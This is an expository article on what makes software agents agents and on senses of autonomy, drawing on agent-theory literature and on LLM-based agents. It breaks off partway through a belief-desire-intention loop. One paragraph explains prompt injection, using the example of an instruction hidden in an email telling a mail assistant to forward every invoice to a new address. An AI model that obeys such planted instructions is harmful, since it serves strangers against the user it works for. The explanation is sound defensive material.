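# Autonomy and Initiative in Software Agents: How Agents Form Goals, Perceive, Respond and Learn

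## What is a software agent, and how does it differ from an ordinary program?

In computer science, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it over time to pursue goals. A mobile robot is an agent. So is a program that moves through a computer's file system and compresses or backs up the files it finds. The program is a software agent because it has no body and works entirely inside a computer. Other software agents work in databases, on networks or alongside a person at a keyboard.

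Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) paid rather little attention to agents until the middle or late 1980s. Interest then grew quickly, and the consultancy Ovum predicted an agent industry worth some $3.5 billion by 2000, but researchers still did not agree on what "agent" meant. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who build agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. They thought people building useful things need not worry about the disagreement, but they feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

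Every software agent is also a program, so a definition of an agent is useful only if it excludes some programs. Several of the best-known definitions exclude none, or do not clearly exclude any.

### Percepts, actions, goals and environments

Most definitions use the same four terms. The environment is whatever the agent senses and acts on. A percept is a piece of information the agent takes in about the environment, an action is something it does to the environment, and a goal is a state of affairs it acts to bring about or maintain. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describe an agent by specifying these four things. For a robot that sorts parts, the environment is a conveyor belt, the percepts are pixels of varying intensity, the actions are picking up parts and dropping them into bins,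 and the goal is to have each part in the correct bin. For a program that teaches English, the percepts are typed words and the environment is a set of students.

The scheme of sensors and effectors works just as well for a program, whose percepts and actions are strings of bits. Oren Etzioni and colleagues described a "softbot", or software robot, that operates a Unix computer by issuing commands. Its sensors are commands such as `ls`, which lists files, and its effectors, the parts with which it acts, are commands such as `mv`, which moves them.

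Russell and Norvig note that an agent's goal need not exist inside the agent, since it may simply be the standard by which the designer judges the result. On that reading, any program that somebody wrote for a purpose has a goal.

The word "agent" is ambiguous in everyday English. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) distinguish between an agent as one who acts and an agent as one who acts in place of another with permission, as a travel agent does. They treat the first use as basic because anyone who acts for somebody else also acts. Definitions of software agents differ partly because some draw on the first use, some on the second and some on both.

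### Five definitions and a payroll program

Franklin and Graesser compared about ten definitions of an agent then in circulation, repeatedly checking whether each would count a payroll program as one. Such a program reads the hours and pay rates of a firm's staff, calculates the wages, prints the payslips and stops, and hardly anybody would call it an agent. One of the definitions, by José Brustoloni, admits only systems that act in the real world and so excludes software altogether. Five of the definitions are worth considering in order of strictness, though the order is rough because they do not nest neatly inside one another.

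The loosest definition of an agent comes from Russell and Norvig, who include anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, a payroll program is an agent, because it perceives the hours and acts by printing. Franklin and Graesser point out that by this reasoning every program is an agent. Distinguishing agents from other programs requires restricting what counts as an environment, as sensing or as acting.

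Russell and Norvig's notion of an agent does not explain how an agent differs from an ordinary program. They count a pocket calculator's square-root function as an agent, with keystrokes as its percepts and the displayed number as its action. They also count a clock, though as a degenerate agent, because nothing outside it affects what it does. They offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of sorting the world into agents and everything else. They are interested in how well an agent acts, judged by an outside measure of success, which is a sensible focus for a chapter on design.

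Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gives a more demanding definition. In *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995), she defines autonomous agents as computational systems that "inhabit some complex, dynamic environment", sense and act there autonomously, and in doing so "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether this excludes the payroll program. It was designed for a task, paying the staff, and a large firm where people join and leave and tax tables change every year is not obviously a simple or static environment. Whether the program counts as an agent then depends on the word "autonomously", which the definition leaves unexplained.

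*Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems* (Hayes-Roth, 1993), a Stanford report that became a journal article in 1995, defines intelligent agents as systems that continuously perceive changing conditions, act to affect them, and reason in order to interpret what they perceive and choose what to do. Perception may sometimes drive action directly, without reasoning first, as in a reflex. The report's running example is Guardian, an experimental agent for monitoring patients in intensive care, where about a hundred variables may arrive several times a second and an urgent change requires an immediate reaction. Franklin and Graesser do not test their payroll program against this definition, but the word "continuously" would be enough to exclude it, because the program reads its input at the start of a run and does not respond if somebody resigns halfway through. The reasoning requirement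 would exclude far fewer programs, since working out a person's tax from a set of rules is an inference of a kind.

IBM began from the other everyday sense of "agent", someone who acts for somebody else. *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, a 1996 IBM technical paper, defines intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program with "some degree of autonomy", using some knowledge of what the user wants. The wording is nearly the same as in the IBM white paper that Franklin and Graesser quote. They ask whether "some degree" might cover the payroll program, and then what would follow if the program called itself on a certain day of the month.

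IBM's own worked example starts from a clock. An agent looks after a program for reading Internet newsgroups, and one of its rules is to check the news every half-hour. When a timer signals half past the hour, the agent has the program refresh. The program finds a new article about Java security, and the agent follows another rule to file it in a collection that the user has asked for. IBM even allows an agent's goals to be contained in a simple script that runs in response to an event. A payroll script that starts itself on the 28th comes close to fitting that description. IBM marks a minimum threshold for agents on a chart with axes for intelligence, agency and mobility, but the accompanying text gives no rule for deciding whether a given program meets it.

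The fifth definition became the standard starting point for later lists. Wooldridge and Jennings call a hardware or software system an agent if it has four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
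- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something there changes.
- Pro-activeness: besides responding, it takes the initiative and behaves in a goal-directed way.

Franklin and Graesser consider a payroll program with a graphical interface and "a decidedly primitive communication language". The interface would give it a claim to social ability, and running overnight unattended would give it a claim to modest autonomy. But it would ignore changes during a run and do nothing toward a goal beyond what its caller had started. This definition excludes it because it lacks reactivity and pro-activeness.

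*Applications of Intelligent Agents*, by Jennings and Wooldridge, clarifies the autonomy condition by comparing agents with objects in object-oriented programming. An object controls access to its own data and has procedures, called methods, that other objects can call. It has no control over whether a method runs once another object calls it. Agents instead send each other requests, and the recipient decides whether to act on them. The payroll program is like an object in this respect, because it runs whenever it is called.

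Wooldridge and Jennings call their four properties a weak notion of agency and regard it as relatively uncontentious. In practice, people used the weak notion very loosely. Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate it with a passage by Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel that allows agents to be as simple as subroutines, the small procedures that a larger program calls. A group at Apple had included persistence in its own definition specifically to exclude subroutines.

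A system is an agent in the strong sense if it has the four properties and its designers also conceive or build it in terms that people normally apply to one another, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers included emotions, and others gave their agents a cartoon face. An agent with explicit beliefs and intentions may still be able to do very little. The vocabulary alone does not distinguish agents from other things, since one can describe a light switch as believing that somebody wants the current on. Wooldridge and Jennings mention further attributes from the literature: mobility across a network, and the assumptions that an agent will not knowingly pass on false information, has no goals that conflict with those of other agents, and acts to achieve its goals as far as its beliefs permit.

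### Franklin and Graesser's own definition

Franklin and Graesser suspected that every definition of an agent grew out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs grew out of people, most other animals, some mobile robots, software agents and the simulated creatures of artificial life. They looked for what these examples share so they could define the broadest class of agents first and narrow it later.

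Franklin and Graesser's definition has five parts. An autonomous agent is a system "situated within and a part of an environment", so a system can be an agent in one environment and not in another. A robot with only visual sensors, for example, is not an agent in the dark. The system "senses that environment and acts on it", and nobody else has to feed it input or interpret its output. It does this "over time", meaning continually and not just once. It acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", which may come from evolved drives or from goals that a designer put in, so "own" is a weaker requirement than it seems. Finally, its actions affect what it senses later.

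Two of these conditions, that an agent acts over time and that its actions affect what it senses later, distinguish agents from ordinary programs. The payroll program meets neither. Its output would not normally change what it reads next, and it runs once and then, as Franklin and Graesser put it, "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. They hold that most ordinary programs fail at least one of these conditions, however generously one chooses the environment.

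The first test, whether a program's output affects its later input, is less secure than they suggest. A payroll program usually has to keep a running total of each person's pay for the year, which it writes to a file in March and reads back in April. If the file belongs to the environment, the program's output does affect its later input. Only the second test, continuity, can then exclude the program, and the self-starting version is again a problem. The payroll program alone is inactive for most of the month, but the program together with the scheduler that wakes it runs all the time, and the definition doesn't specify whether the scheduler is part of the system. One could fairly answer that the pair still responds only to the date, but that reply relies on reactivity rather than continuity.

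The tests work better on a spell checker, where the task stays the same and only the way the program works changes. A checker that somebody runs over a finished document is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that watches the typing and corrects words on the fly "might well be an agent", since each correction changes the text it is watching and it keeps running as long as the writer keeps typing. Franklin and Graesser conclude that tasks do not define software agents, although a task can be specified so that only an agent could carry it out. Continuity also matters for groups. When several scheduling programs arrange an appointment for their users, each may be an agent, but the group is not, because it disbands once it has found a date.

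Even a thermostat counts as an agent under this definition. It has one or two senses, a single action and an extremely simple control mechanism, but it sits in a room and keeps measuring the temperature and switching the heating, which changes the temperature it will measure next. A bacterium counts too. Franklin and Graesser accept both results as a risk of any definition, and they concede that the class is too large to be of much use as it stands. They therefore add properties, each of which picks out a smaller class.

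| Property | Meaning | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | responds in time to changes in the environment | every agent |
| Autonomous | controls its own actions | every agent |
| Goal-oriented (pro-active) | does more than respond to the environment | every agent |
| Temporally continuous | runs as a continuous process | every agent |
| Communicative | communicates with other agents, perhaps including people | some agents |
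| Learning (adaptive) | changes its behaviour in the light of experience | some agents |
| Mobile | moves itself from one machine to another | some agents |
| Flexible | does not follow a script | some agents |
| Character | has a believable personality and emotional state | some agents |

Franklin and Graesser treat communication as optional, whereas Wooldridge and Jennings require it of every agent. But the thermostat is hard to reconcile with the third row. Franklin and Graesser say that a goal-oriented agent "does not simply act in response to the environment", and a thermostat does only that. So either the thermostat is not an agent, or an agent can have an agenda without being goal-oriented, and some agents lack one of the four supposedly universal properties.

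Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, deny that a thermostat is an agent. They grant that it is autonomous and situated in an environment, as is `xbiff`, a small Unix program that shows an icon when new mail arrives. But they hold that neither is an agent because neither is capable of flexible action, which requires a system to be responsive, pro-active and social (a different use of "flexible" from the one in the table). Jennings and Wooldridge discuss the same two examples and call both agents, though not intelligent ones. The two texts share two authors and agree on the facts about the thermostat, so the dispute is about what the word "agent" should cover. Both texts still place the thermostat outside the boundary they consider important, while Franklin and Graesser place it inside theirs. The main thing the stricter boundary adds is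 initiative.

### Agents built on language models

In a language-model agent, a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) chooses actions in a loop, using tools and receiving their results. A coding agent, for example, receives a report of a software fault, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and uses the results to decide what to try next. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives a shorter definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The classic vocabulary for agents still fits fairly well. The writer Chip Huyen, whose guide Willison recommends, treats tools that only read as an agent's sensors and tools that change something as its actuators, another word for effectors.

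Definitions of LLM-based agents have the same problem. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) deliberately defines an AI agent minimally, as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. A single call that translates one sentence is then an agent, much as the calculator's square-root function was in 1995. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, draws the line roughly where Franklin and Graesser did. It requires an agent to maintain a goal-directed loop with its environment, which excludes single model calls and fixed scripts, such as the payroll program, that do not revise their behaviour as observations change.

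Some definitions require more than a loop. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows by what determines the next step. In a workflow, a programmer has laid out the path in code, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. In one of the guide's workflows, one model writes a draft, a second criticises it, and the first revises it, repeatedly. Output feeds into later input, and the system may run for some time, but Anthropic still classes it as a workflow because the programmer fixed the order of steps in advance. Requiring the model to direct its own process adds a condition that is missing from Franklin and Graesser's two tests and is closer to what Wooldridge and Jennings meant by control over one's own actions.

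Continuity, on the other hand, has become a looser requirement. A coding agent commonly stops when it has finished its task and then, like the payroll program, does nothing until it is run again. Within a task, though, it persists over many steps, and nobody could predict at the start how many it would take.

The idea that an agent acts for someone else has also returned. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI told journalists an agent is a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user", which is close to IBM's 1996 wording. Customers may authorize a shopping agent to act for them by handing over a credit card, and the experts in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* advise people to think twice before doing so.

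In most of these accounts, a coding agent differs from a payroll program in having autonomy, reactivity (also called responsiveness), initiative (also called pro-activeness), and goals that are in some sense its own. Some researchers add the ability to form new goals. Researchers disagree about learning. Franklin and Graesser make it optional, whereas Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous only to the extent that its own experience determines what it does.

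## What does it mean to call an agent autonomous?

"Autonomy" combines the Greek words for "self" and "law". It means self-government when applied to a city or a person, but it has at least four meanings when applied to software. A program may be called autonomous because it works without anyone intervening, controls its own actions, does not depend on some particular person or program, or sets its own goals. Writers on agents often shift between these meanings, though a program can be autonomous in one sense but not another.

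A mail assistant might work for one employee of a firm, filing incoming messages and answering the routine ones. If the employee told it to send the firm's client list to a private address, it would refuse, because the firm has a rule against that. Theorists would disagree about whether this assistant has any autonomy.

### Working unattended and being able to refuse

In the least demanding sense, an agent is autonomous if it operates without intervention, which is the first half of Wooldridge and Jennings's condition for autonomy. *On Autonomy*, Andrea Omicini's university lecture slides from 2013, quotes a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned vehicles that uses the word in much the same way. In the roadmap, an automatic system follows a path that someone has given it and corrects small disturbances, while an autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach "a human-directed goal". Even at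 the highest of the roadmap's four levels, "fully autonomous", people supply the goals and may change them or step in. By this standard the mail assistant is autonomous while it works through the night's messages, but not while a draft is waiting for the employee's approval.

The second half of Wooldridge and Jennings's condition is that an agent controls its own actions and internal state. In their comparison, this control separates agents from objects. Omicini, following James Odell, presents this contrast as the last step in the history of programming. An operator started the earliest programs, other code invoked subroutines and later objects, and only an agent decides for itself whether to run.

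A refusal is limited evidence of such control, because an object that represents a bank account may also refuse a withdrawal if a programmer has put a balance check inside the method. The method still runs whenever something calls it, and the object does nothing between calls. The mail assistant keeps reading and filing when nobody has asked it for anything, so it controls when it acts as well as how it responds. Omicini treats autonomy in this sense as the only defining feature of an agent and derives pro-activeness from it. On this account, an agent has its own process and some criterion for governing it, which may or may not be a goal.

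Neither of these senses of autonomy depends on where the agent's criterion came from. But the assistant withholds the client list because of a rule the firm wrote, and some theorists count that against calling it autonomous.

### Autonomous from whom, and in what?

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation, so an agent is always autonomous from something or someone. Castelfranchi's later comment in a collection edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, adds that an agent is autonomous from somebody "as for" something, which may be a skill, a resource, planning, perception or permission to act. The mail assistant may be autonomous from the employee in how it words a reply but dependent on the employee for the mailbox password. Castelfranchi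 (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, adds that autonomy also depends on context. An assistant that answers freely in an ordinary week may need permission for every message during a lawsuit.

The 1995 account begins with autonomy from the environment, or stimulus autonomy. Castelfranchi uses the name "Descartes problem" for the question of how outside events can affect an agent's behaviour without simply causing it. The proposed solution is "cognitive reactivity", which Castelfranchi explained in 2011 as reacting to what a stimulus means for the agent's goals. The agent acts if the stimulus means that a goal is unsatisfied and does nothing if it means that the goal is already satisfied. The mail assistant might file an invoice without comment on most days but alert the employee when the employee is waiting for it.

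A thermostat does rather well on that test, because its setting determines whether a reading of 18 degrees turns the heating on. But for Castelfranchi, an agent's autonomy from the present stimulus also comes from anticipating the possible outcomes of its actions, which a thermostat does not do.

Social autonomy is autonomy from other agents, people included. Castelfranchi divides it into executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a task, and motivational autonomy, which requires that the agent have goals of its own. Omicini lists the conditions from the 1995 paper for a "fully socially autonomous agent", which come to this:

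- It has goals that do not derive from anybody else's will.
- It decides between conflicting goals, whether they are its own or come from outside.
- It can take on another agent's goal, which is called goal adoption, but only as the result of such a decision.
- It adopts the goal only if it sees this as a way of achieving some goal of its own.
- Nobody can change its goals directly. Anyone who wants to do so has to change its beliefs.
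- Nobody can change its beliefs automatically either, because the agent itself decides, by several criteria, what to believe.

The result is what Castelfranchi calls a "double filter" against influence. Suppose a colleague wants the mail assistant to move an appointment. The colleague must first convince it of something, such as that the room is no longer free, and the assistant will accept the claim only if it finds it relevant and credible. Judging that takes some ability to examine its own beliefs. The new belief must then give the assistant a reason to move the appointment, based on goals it already has.

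Threats and promises can get past the goal filter but not the belief filter. If somebody offers a bookkeeper money to believe that two and two make five, the bookkeeper may say so and even keep the accounts that way, but the offer is not evidence about the sum, so it cannot produce the belief. Castelfranchi calls this the "Pascal law", presumably after Blaise Pascal, who argued for belief in God from what the believer stands to gain. A credible threat can still change what an agent does, because the agent comes to believe that refusing will have bad consequences and may adopt the other's goal to avoid them.

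An assistant that runs on a language model can fail these conditions in a way that nobody had to consider in 1995. The model receives its instructions and the messages it reads as one stream of text, so it may obey an instruction contained in a message, such as to forward every invoice to a new address. This attack is known as prompt injection. When it works, a stranger has given the assistant a goal without offering it any reason, and neither filter has operated. Such an assistant is less autonomous from strangers than a clerk who would question the request, even if it runs unattended for many hours.

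The most contestable condition is that an autonomous agent adopts other agents' goals only for its own ends. Castelfranchi later defined goal adoption without it:

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (BEL x (Goal y p)))

Here x adopts y's goal p when x has p as a goal relative to its belief that y has p as a goal, and only for as long as it holds that belief. The assistant looks for a train to Leeds because it believes that the employee wants to go there, and stops looking when the employee cancels the trip. Agents adopt goals for different reasons. Adam Smith's butcher feeds customers out of self-interest, partners work for a result they both want, and sometimes an agent helps without any further goal. The 2011 slides allow for this altruistic case and state that autonomous does not mean selfish, which is less strict than the 1995 condition.

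An agent can also meet the 1995 condition too easily. If designers give the assistant a single motive, to please its employee, then every order it obeys serves its own ends, and even a completely servile program meets the condition. The condition is a meaningful test only if the assistant has other ends that an order could conflict with.

Even an agent that met every condition would not be free of other agents, and Castelfranchi argued that dependence and power should limit its autonomy. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) hold that an agent is either autonomous from others or dependent on them for a particular resource and goal. Membership of a group takes away some autonomy but may also add some, because the group can supply powers and resources that the agent lacked. Influence also limits autonomy. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi's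 book *Cognitive and Social Action*, observes that agents can be wrong about their own interests. Others can therefore lead them to adopt goals that do them no good, entirely by influencing their beliefs, as the double filter requires.

### What delegation leaves to the agent

Most software agents act for somebody, so in practice the interesting question is how much autonomy an agent has while it carries out someone else's task. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), Castelfranchi treated delegation and goal adoption as the basic ingredients of exchange, cooperation and organisation. Two years later, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi worked out what the delegate's autonomy consists of.

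Under their broad definition, A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. In weak delegation, B need not know about this. A expects B to act anyway, prefers to get the result that way and so does nothing. For example, a member of a mailing list may leave spam alone because the moderator always deletes it. Strict delegation rests on an agreement in which B commits itself to A, and both believe that A is relying on B and that B intends to do the task. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, distinguishes these from the narrower notion usual in organisations, where the delegator also passes on resources, powers and some responsibility or duty. An employee who lets the mail assistant answer in the firm's name has passed on a power, but it is much less clear that anyone can pass on responsibility to a program.

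The delegate's autonomy depends partly on how closely the delegator specifies the task. "Move this message to the invoices folder" is closed delegation, because the delegate only has to carry it out. "See that the accounts department has what it needs by Friday" is open delegation, because the delegate has to find a plan. "Call the client if necessary" is open in another way, because the delegate has to judge whether a call is necessary. People sometimes delegate openly for convenience or because they lack skill, but Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that often the delegator cannot specify the task, because success depends on local, up-to-date knowledge that only the delegate will have. They conclude that delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some degree, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions.

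Autonomy also depends on who checks the result. A may check it, leave the checking to B or a third agent, or drop the check. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, B becomes more autonomous from A as A specifies less, gives up more of the checking or hands it to B, and leaves more decisions to B's discretion. These can vary separately, so the assistant may write replies as it likes and still have to submit each one to the employee.

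They then name three kinds of autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy carries out a plan that A has fully specified. An agent with planning autonomy chooses its own plan for a goal that A has set, and an agent with goal autonomy may have or find goals. "Executive" is narrower here than in Castelfranchi's comment in Duch and colleagues, where an agent that only executes orders may still have some freedom over timing and means.

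When A delegates a task to B with any discretion, B may do something other than what A asked, and Falcone and Castelfranchi classify B's help by how far it departs from the request. Literal help is exactly what A asked for, and overhelp adds to it. In critical help, B achieves the result by a different plan, and in critical overhelp, B both changes the plan and adds to the result. In hypercritical help, B serves goals or interests that A overlooked, and so neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves the delegated result. The mail assistant gives hypercritical help if it withholds the client list to save the employee from a disciplinary hearing, but it is not helping the employee if it withholds the list for the firm's sake.

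B may come into conflict with A even when it means well. B may upset other parts of A's plan, A may know that B's alternative will not work, or B may exceed its role. They warn that a more intelligent and autonomous agent obeys less promptly and is more likely to produce something other than what the delegator expected. Their paper leaves the method of adjusting this balance during operation to later work and does not consider the delegate's own goals.

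### The strong view and the weak view

In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno take the strong view that an autonomous agent generates its own goals from motivations, meaning standing desires or preferences such as greed. Autonomy is then absolute, because a system either can generate goals or cannot. The weak view equates autonomy with independence, which comes in degrees. Luck and d'Inverno accept independence as a useful approximation because engineers can measure it. *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, a longer treatment by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, gives work by Barber and Martin as an example. In that work, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, an agent that shares the decision has less as the number of participants grows, and an agent with no say has none.

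Luck and d'Inverno doubt that independence is the same as autonomy, because autonomous agents depend on others all the time. In the longer paper, a researcher who cannot finish an article alone asks a colleague to help. The researcher needs help to finish the article but did not need it to form the goal of writing it. The colleague is free to refuse, whereas an agent without autonomy has no choice about the goals it adopts. An agent may even submit to another's authority, as people defer to experts, and Luck and colleagues still count it as autonomous if it generated the goal of submitting because this served its own interests.

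This seems to contradict Castelfranchi, for whom an agent that depends on others for a resource is to that extent not autonomous from them. Much of the disagreement is over which relation to call autonomy. Castelfranchi can describe the researcher as autonomous in having the goal and dependent in achieving it, and Luck and d'Inverno cite Castelfranchi's notion of goal autonomy in support of their own view. They still differ over whether goal generation is all or nothing. Luck and colleagues say that it is, while "ignoring possibilities of degrees of goal generation". But an agent might generate goals about filing and never about payments, or generate goals only when its employee is on holiday. If such cases matter, it makes sense again to ask what the agent is autonomous in, and in which context.

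On the strong view, nobody can control an autonomous agent's autonomy from outside, by definition. Luck and d'Inverno suggest that designers can instead give the agent motivations that constrain and guide it, so that control is "on-board". How internal this control is can be debated, since a designer who picks the motivations has decided in advance much of what the agent will want. Luc Steels, whom they cite, argued that most robots are not autonomous, because they remain under their designers' control. He required an autonomous system to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. Luck and colleagues also speculate about ways to coerce agents in settings where users must be able to intervene, including some analogue of drugging or hypnosis.

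Autonomy is not always desirable. It gives agents flexibility and robustness in a changing world, but Luck and d'Inverno think the strong kind could be very dangerous in agents that control tanks or missiles, and they note that many problems suited to agents do not need it. The employee who uses the mail assistant would probably be alarmed if it decided on its own to improve the firm's relations with its competitors.

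### The objection from the philosophy of action

Some philosophers would say that all of these accounts set the standard too low. *I Act Therefore I Live* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes the position of Donald Davidson, the best-known analytic philosopher of action. Davidson held that an agent acts on reasons, so it must have beliefs, desires and intentions. To believe something is to take it to be true, which requires the concepts of truth and falsity and therefore, for Davidson, a language shared with others. He concluded that only human beings qualify. Most philosophers who define autonomous action also require an agent to be aware of its motives and evaluate them, choose between courses of action and have a feeling of agency. They hold that only a system with these capacities can deserve credit or blame. By that standard, the mail assistant's refusal is not an action.

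One reply is that engineers use "autonomous" in a different sense. In AI research, as Tomczyk describes it, an autonomous system can independently change its states and the rules that govern those changes, while serving a purpose that its designer specified. Using the word this way doesn't require claiming that the system deserves blame. Luck and d'Inverno say that it matters little what one calls autonomy so long as the software is robust and flexible enough. Tomczyk complains that researchers seldom explain what "independently" means, which is a fair criticism of much of the literature, though hardly of Castelfranchi. The reply also fails once people want to hold the software responsible, because then the philosophers' conditions are the relevant ones.

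Enactivists instead deny that agency needs language. They hold that cognition arises from an organism's bodily activity in its environment. Tomczyk reports three conditions from Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde: an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by norms. The norms must be the agent's own. A person with Parkinson's disease is not the agent of the tremor, although it starts inside the body, because it achieves nothing the person values. A bacterium that swims towards sugar, by contrast, is acting towards a state that is good for it.

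This defence gives little support for calling the mail assistant autonomous, because the assistant's designers decided where it ends and the mail server begins, and a good reply is one that suits the employee. Tomczyk leaves open whether an artificial system could some day become autonomous in this way through non-biological processes. Antonio Chella, another contributor to the collection by Duch and colleagues, doubts that any agent can be seriously autonomous without a body that it uses over a long period to pursue its own goals.

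Language models have weakened one part of Davidson's case. His language requirement once excluded every program, but an assistant that runs on a language model can give a reason for its refusal and answer questions about it. A follower of Davidson can still doubt that the assistant acted on the reason it gave, or that it has any concept of truth, but will need to argue for each doubt.

### One assistant, several verdicts

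| Sense of "autonomous" | Is the mail assistant autonomous? |
|---|---|
| Works without intervention | Yes, except when a draft needs approval |
| Controls its own actions and state | Yes: it runs its own process and may refuse |
| Does not merely respond to stimuli | Yes, if its goals change how it treats the same message |
| Plans a delegated task | Yes for "keep the clients informed", no for "file this" |
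| Is independent of the employee | Yes for wording, no for access to the mailbox |
| Has goals of its own and filters influence | No: the employee and the firm set its goals, and a message may plant another |
| Generates goals from motivations | No |
| Acts for reasons, in Davidson's sense | No |
| Has an identity and norms of its own | No |

AI developers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used "autonomous" in the senses nearest the top of the table. OpenAI's definition combines delegation with operation without intervention, and Anthropic's amounts to what Falcone and Castelfranchi call planning autonomy. Neither definition requires the agent to have a goal that nobody gave it. A coding agent that works unattended for a day is more autonomous in these senses than a predecessor that managed an hour, but it may have no more motivational autonomy.

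Refusal complicates how developers use the word "autonomous". They train language models to decline certain requests, so, unlike an object, an agent that runs on such a model does not do everything its user asks. Because the grounds for refusing come largely from the developer's policy and training, the agent is in this respect autonomous from its user but not from its developer.

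## How does an agent perceive change and respond to it without losing its goal?

An agent can control its actions and still act badly because it has missed a change in its environment. Suppose the mail assistant is arranging a meeting for Thursday when one of the five guests writes that they can't meet that day. If the assistant ignores new mail until it has finished, it will invite people to a meeting that cannot go ahead. If it rethinks the whole task whenever a message arrives, it may never send the invitations. Wooldridge and Jennings require every agent to be both reactive and pro-active, but their definition does not settle how an agent should balance the two.

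### Selecting what to perceive

No agent takes in everything around it. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, describe how an agent selects, using Z, a mathematical notation for specifying programs. They treat an environment as a set of attributes, meaning features that something could perceive. Their function canperceive takes the environment and the agent's perceiving actions, such as looking or opening a file, and returns the attributes within the agent's reach at that moment. Another function, willperceive, takes those attributes and the agent's goals and returns the smaller set that the agent actually perceives. Put together:

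actual percepts = willperceive(goals, canperceive(environment, perceiving actions))

The mail assistant can read any message in the mailbox and every calendar in the firm, but it cannot sense the weather. While arranging the meeting, it reads only the guests' replies and their free hours on Thursday. Luck and d'Inverno distinguish what an agent can perceive from what it does perceive because its resources are limited and it can seldom attend to everything within reach.

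Perception is optional in this scheme. Luck and d'Inverno count a cup as an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it then serves a goal, even though it perceives nothing and cannot. Few other writers would call a cup an agent. Luck and d'Inverno also hold that a thing without goals responds directly to its environment and has no use for percepts. This point is more useful because it implies that the relevance of a change depends on the agent's goals.

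An agent that selects what it perceives by its goals can miss an important change. If the project behind the meeting collapses, the news may come from someone who is not a guest, and an assistant that reads only the guests' replies will keep trying to book the room. The designer therefore has to make sure that willperceive lets through evidence against the goal as well as evidence about how to reach it.

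Luck and d'Inverno's framework leaves out changes in an agent's goals and events the agent doesn't cause, both of which matter in a changing world. If an agent's goals change, they treat the result as a different agent, so an agent can't lose its goal, but only because of how they define agents. The framework also makes the next state of the environment depend only on its present state and the agent's actions, so nothing else happens while the agent is choosing what to do.

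### Responding in time

Definitions of reactivity require a timely response but rarely give a time limit, and no single limit would suit every agent. IBM's newsgroup agent could check for articles every half-hour, because an article on Java security would still be there at the next check. Guardian, the intensive-care monitor, would be useless if it checked that rarely. A response is timely if it takes effect before the situation that called for it has passed. That depends on how long the situation lasts and how long the agent takes to sense, decide and act.

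Deciding is often the slowest part of responding, and a designer can shorten it by working out the responses beforehand. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, relied heavily on this approach in the subsumption architecture, published in 1986. Such a robot has no central planner and no overall model of the world. Its control system is a stack of layers, each connecting sensors to motors through small, simple machines that run all the time. In Brooks's example, the lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it toward distant places. A higher layer can briefly override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running and needs no information about the layers above it.

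Such a robot reacts quickly because the path from sensor to motor is short. It also keeps its goal, in a sense, without having to remember or restore it, because the goal is built into a layer that never stops running. If somebody steps in front of the robot, the avoidance layer turns it aside at once while the exploring layer continues to work out a heading, and the robot returns to its course when the way is clear. Software can also be built from subsumption layers, as in Sumpy, a file-tidying program by Franklin and colleagues, though some researchers would say that reaction in the full sense needs a physical body.

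The designer of a layered system has to foresee the situations it will meet. A layered mail assistant could have a rule for guests who decline an invitation, but it could not work out whether a meeting is still worth holding without the finance director, because nothing in it represents the meeting's purpose. Working that out takes explicit goals and time to reason about them.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

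The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is the standard design for reasoning about goals. It stores beliefs about the world, possible goals, and intentions, which are the goals it has committed itself to, along with a plan for achieving them. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the control loop, which repeats for as long as the agent runs:

1. Take in the next percept and update the beliefs.
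2. Decide whether to reconsider the intentions. If not, go to step 5.
3. Generate options, which are goals that the agent could pursue given its beliefs and its present intentions.
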